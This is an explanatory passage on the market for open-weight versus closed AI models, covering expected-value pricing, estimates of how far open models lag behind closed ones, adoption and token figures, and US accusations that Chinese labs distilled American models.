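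If c is one dollar, the closed model has an expected gain of $7.50 on a task worth $10, compared with $6.40 for the open one. On a task worth $3, the open model is the better choice, with a gain of $1.85 compared with $1.55. An hour of a programmer's time is worth far more than the break-even value of $4.50, so at these success rates the closed model would be the better purchase for most professional work despite costing ten times as much.

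By the same reasoning, the most the closed lab can charge is the open model's price plus V times the difference in success rates. For the $10 task, with success rates of 85 percent for the closed model and 65 percent for the open one, that is $0.10 plus $2.00, or $2.10. If the open model reached 95 percent of the closed one's success rate, it would complete about 81 percent of tasks, and the maximum would drop to about 53 cents. A lab charging a dollar would have to cut its price nearly in half to keep that customer. The participants are right about the direction of the effect, but while the open model completes only 65 percent of tasks, the closed lab can still charge much more than the open model's price.

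One real pair of models comes close to the participants' case. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described a Kimi model from the Chinese lab Moonshot shortly before its weights were due for release. Moonshot charged half as much for it as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 against Claude's 58, or about 95 percent of Claude's score. Any estimate of when Claude is worth the extra money can only be rough, because the scores combine several tests and are not success rates, and the prices are per unit of text. If each point were one percentage point of success and both models used the same amount of text, Claude would be worth it only on tasks whose value is more than about 17 times the price of using Claude for them.

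| Comparison | Difference in success rates | Open model's price | Closed model wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical open model at 65 percent, closed model at 85 percent | 20 points | 0.1c | V > 4.5c |
| Hypothetical open model at 95 percent of the same closed model's success rate | 4.25 points | 0.1c | V > 21c |
| Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5, treating scores as success rates | 3 points | 0.5c | V > 17c |

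A failure may also cost more than the lost value of the task. A wrong change to a payment system, for example, can do damage that takes days to repair. If an undetected failure costs an extra L, the buyer should replace V with V + L, which favours the more reliable model even when the task itself is worth little.

On the other hand, a buyer who can detect failures cheaply can use both models. With automatic tests, the buyer in the first example could send every task to the open model and pass only the failures to the closed one. The buyer would pay 0.1c for each task and a further c for the 35 percent that the open model failed, or 0.45c on average. Together the two models would solve at least the 85 percent of tasks that the closed model solves alone. The closed lab would keep the customer but lose about two thirds of the work, even though its model was better and, on valuable tasks, worth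 its full price. The participants didn't discuss this arrangement, but it may be the most serious threat that a mediocre open model poses to a closed lab.

Long tasks favour the closed model because small errors compound. If an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row, and each step succeeds or fails independently, a model that is 99 percent reliable per step has an 82 percent chance of finishing the task, while one that is 95 percent reliable has only a 36 percent chance. If the weaker model cost a tenth as much, it would be the better purchase for a single step worth less than 22.5 times the closed model's price for that step. For the whole job, that holds only if the job is worth less than about twice the closed model's price for all 20 steps.

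Real agents often notice a mistake and go back, so the effect is usually weaker than this. The rates of 65 and 85 percent in the first example already describe whole tasks, so multiplying them over the steps inside each task would count the same errors twice. But a project that needed five such tasks in a row, with no chance to repair a failure, would succeed 44 percent of the time with the closed model and 12 percent with the open one.

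This helps explain why the participants had seen developers who used a model for one short answer at a time content with DeepSeek V2, while those building agents stayed with Claude. A model that can do "95 percent of what closed source can do" is a very different product if the figure refers to single steps rather than finished jobs.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer can buy either model. A Chinese company that Anthropic refuses to serve will compare an open model with other Chinese products, so Claude's price hardly matters to it.

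### Li's question at AGI-Next

A year after the session, Li raised the problem of chasing with some of the people doing it, on a panel he moderated on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit initiated by a Tsinghua University laboratory. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) lists the speakers as Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, which had just gone public in Hong Kong; Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen; Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent; and Yang Qiang, a founder of federated learning, a way of training a shared model without pooling everyone's data. Zhipu and Alibaba were both leading publishers of open weights.

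Li opened by calling 2025 a brilliant year for Chinese open models. He later asked how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's leading AI company in three to five years.

Yao was fairly optimistic. He said that Chinese teams quickly reproduce a method once somebody has discovered it, and often improve on parts of it. But he worried about the supply of advanced chips and about how few people in China were willing to take risks on a new paradigm. Yang was hopeful too, and compared AI with the internet, which began in America but produced some of its most successful applications in China.

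Lin put the chance at about 20 percent and called even that optimistic. He said American labs had far more computing power and used much of it for research on next-generation models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve existing customers. If he is right, a lack of chips may keep Chinese labs behind even if they have vision.

Tang had been blunter in his talk that day. He warned that the success of Chinese open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might be widening, because American labs kept so much of their best work closed.

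## Whether open models have kept pace with closed ones

On public tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind the best closed ones. The evidence published since Tang spoke does not show this gap steadily widening. Researchers disagree more about what the lag means for users and how much the open labs have relied on the closed ones.

### The size of the gap

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, published *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a detailed comparison by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks, because a benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it. They ran most of the tests themselves, set the era's best result to 100 and averaged each model's relative scores, so scores from different eras are not comparable.

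The first era's tests were school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. Llama 2 averaged 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. The article later describes this as a gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Llama 2 was further from the frontier than these scores suggest. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024 with a score of 86, and in December DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5.

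By then, OpenAI had started the second era, of reasoning models, with o1-preview. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of it in January 2025, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May. The third era, of agents, began in late 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and its tests include software engineering and web research.

| Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
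| o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months are counted from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catching-up time halves with each era. Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and the times measure how long open models took to match an early closed model of each era, which was no longer the best by the time they matched it. When R1 caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already ahead of both.

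In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a single scale for the whole period, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each major open release, he counted the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and R1 was 130. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind, and its successor K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. These figures show no steady narrowing, since Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the frontier in 2024 than K3 was two years later.

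The two studies differ partly because closed models improve in jumps. OpenAI launched GPT-4o 71 days before Llama 3.1 came out, and o1-preview 130 days before R1. Yet on SemiAnalysis's tests, Llama 3.1 405B still scored 9.5 points below GPT-4o, and R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview. Raschka measured the time since a closed model first surpassed an open model's level, which can be much shorter than the time open models need to match that closed model.

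A gap in months can also shrink while the gap in points grows. Suppose the best closed model gains 5 points a month and open models are six months behind, so the gap is 30 points. If closed labs speed up to 12 points a month and the lag halves to three months, the gap grows to 36 points, and users of open models are slightly further behind the best model available.

Over shorter periods, the two measures change at different times. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model, while the points gap stays the same until someone releases a new model. K3.1 Pro's launch in October cut the points gap on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index, from 12 to 3, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). By 4 December the same model trailed by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes,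 2026). Closed labs had released stronger models in the meantime. Its lag on the Progress Index grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days had passed.

Other estimates for 2026 are close to Raschka's. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its own combined index. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open software, estimated 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of task a model can complete half the time. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the open one can manage about 7 hours, so the lag hardly matters to somebody whose tasks take an afternoon.

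The participants in Shixiang's January 2025 session estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States. That estimate compares countries, so it includes closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's, and excludes American open ones. The gap between countries now looks similar to the gap between open and closed models because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and R1's lag of a little over four months falls within the participants' range. But on 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Ergo, matched the level closed models had reached 177 days earlier, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. American open models were therefore about three months behind Chinese ones.

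### What the tests miss

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that open labs are good at keeping up on established benchmarks. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he was surprised that closed labs had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power they have. But he says a closed model tends to be more robust and more useful than an open model with the same score.

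In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Lambert argues that a single number for the gap hides which abilities the models have. Benchmarks change as people find new uses for models, their rankings often differ from performance in real work, and labs adjust their training to raise the scores that customers watch. Cloutier and colleagues also make the last point, noting that a lab can build practice exercises that closely resemble a public test.

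*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Training on material close to the public questions would produce this difference, but the private tests may instead cover abilities that open labs have neglected.

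Lambert expects closed labs to gain a further advantage from online reinforcement learning, in which a lab keeps training its model on feedback from users. For example, if a programmer undoes a change that an agent made, the lab can treat this as a sign of failure. A company that runs Kimi on its own machines doesn't have to send Moonshot any such feedback. Moonshot gets some feedback because it also sells access to Kimi, but it sees a smaller share of the model's use as more companies run Kimi themselves.

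In the spring of 2026 Lambert proposed judging open models by whether programmers come to rely on them as agents, rather than by benchmarks. Many programmers had begun relying on Claude Opus 4.5 this way around December 2025, but he wrote in a text carried by PodRocket that no open model had yet had a comparable moment. He expected usage to explode if one did at a price as low as five dollars a month.

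The best reply came in August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote that almost nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do many of the same programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (usually words or parts of words) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March.

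Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models, reported comparable test results in the autumn, which 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) recounts. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark that ran every model in the same agent program, K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69 percent of tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent, and the leading model solved 74 percent.

This is a good answer to the claim that open models can't do agent work, but a weaker one to Lambert's claim about models with equal scores. K3 beat Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined tests, yet the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They credited this partly to Anthropic's software around the model, such as its programming tool Claude Code. Another company could in principle build similar software for Kimi.

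Open models also do much worse on at least one test of scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13, and most of the other open models scored below 10. Flash is a cheap, fast version rather than DeepSeek's best, so the comparison favors OpenAI, but a 50-point gap is hard to explain by model size alone.

### Who uses open models and who pays for them

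Llama was once the usual starting point for people who built on open models. By the middle of 2025, developers had based more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen and about 27,000 on Llama, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, a few months after Llama 4's release.

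Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 summer report as counting 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times as many as from Llama. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives every day. The ratio implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives, so people were still building on Llama, but slowly. Fortune (2026) reported 227 million downloads of Meta's models in 2026 and 418 million of Google's, against 3 billion of Alibaba's over six months.

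These numbers need some care, because Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count, and downloads are weak evidence about frontier models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads of models whose size is known, and those above 100 billion for only 1 percent, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Just 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads, according to theCUBE Research, so a few popular models largely determine any ranking by downloads.

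Download counts don't measure use either. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while one copy of Kimi on a hosting company's servers can serve a whole industry. In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Lambert calls all existing measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on figures from specialist hosting companies, because Amazon and Microsoft, which also host open models, do not appear to say how much of their business comes from them.

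Token counts come closer to measuring actual use, but they depend heavily on whose customers are in the sample. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 open-weight models processed 56 percent of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway, a service that lets developers send requests to many models. Developers who use such a service are probably the most willing to switch models. Mozilla put open models' share at only 20 percent of tokens and 4 percent of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. If both of Mozilla's figures are right, revenue per token is about six times as high for closed models as for open ones.

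The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2 percent. This average can fall when customers move to cheaper models, even if no lab cuts a price, so the drop does not necessarily support the margin argument.

Comparisons of individual models give better evidence. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, but Fable 5 solved only one more task in every hundred. Each additional solved task therefore cost about $942, and few programming tasks are worth that much. The one-point difference may also be due to chance.

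Fable 5 is expensive, however, and closed labs also sell cheaper models. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). In *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), the software company Village compared the best model available at every budget from 1 percent to three times the cost of GPT-5. An open model was the best buy at 41 percent of those budgets in June, but at only 3 percent by the end of October. This is a vendor's own analysis, and it came out five days before K3.1 Pro's weights did. Still, it suggests that closed labs have learned to compete for low-budget work. That benefits their customers even if they never download a model, as the margin argument predicts, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether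 Kimi influenced its prices.

Competition from open models has not stopped Anthropic from growing. SemiAnalysis estimates that it added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue after the general release of Claude Code in May 2025, while open models were catching up quickly on agent tests. By comparison, DeepSeek's autumn funding round was worth roughly $15 billion. The Anthropic figure is revenue, not profit, and the company might have charged more without open rivals. Lambert thinks the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. Outside investors have so far made up some of the difference for open labs, but they will eventually want those labs to earn more than 4 percent of the market's revenue.

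### Dependence on closed models

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese labs of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.ai). According to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), the agencies said the companies had sent requests through multiple routes to get around access limits and had shared bulk-bought premium subscriptions among developers. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

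The American labs had made more specific accusations in February. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

China's foreign ministry replied that the accusations were unfounded and that the country's progress came from technological self-reliance. But in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing concrete. A US official described the talks for Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

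Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of which openly describe distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. They warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other labs' breakthroughs, and participants in Shixiang's session made a similar argument two months later. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

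The main dispute is over how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges is compatible with either view. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would come to 160 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for the initial training of Qwen2.5. No lab could build a leading model from that alone. But DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000 examples, so 16 million is a lot for the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, the skills in which Chinese labs have recently caught up fastest.

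Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not last as American labs got better at detecting distillation. Later events were a partial test of this. Anthropic and others tightened their defences, and for about two months Chinese labs released no flagship model, which many people took as confirmation that those labs relied on distillation. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. 佘 presents it as a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, and reports that Moonshot attributes the earlier K3's improvement to original changes to its architecture and training.

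K3.1 Pro's lag at release was 64 days, shorter than K3's 95, so the tighter defences had not visibly slowed Moonshot. This is evidence against the strongest version of the American claim, but it comes from only one model, and Moonshot could have used answers collected before the defences tightened or found ways around them.

American developers have come to depend on Chinese labs too. According to 腾讯科技's account of the Hugging Face report, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. If Washington stopped distillation and this slowed the Chinese labs, those American developers would have weaker models to build on.
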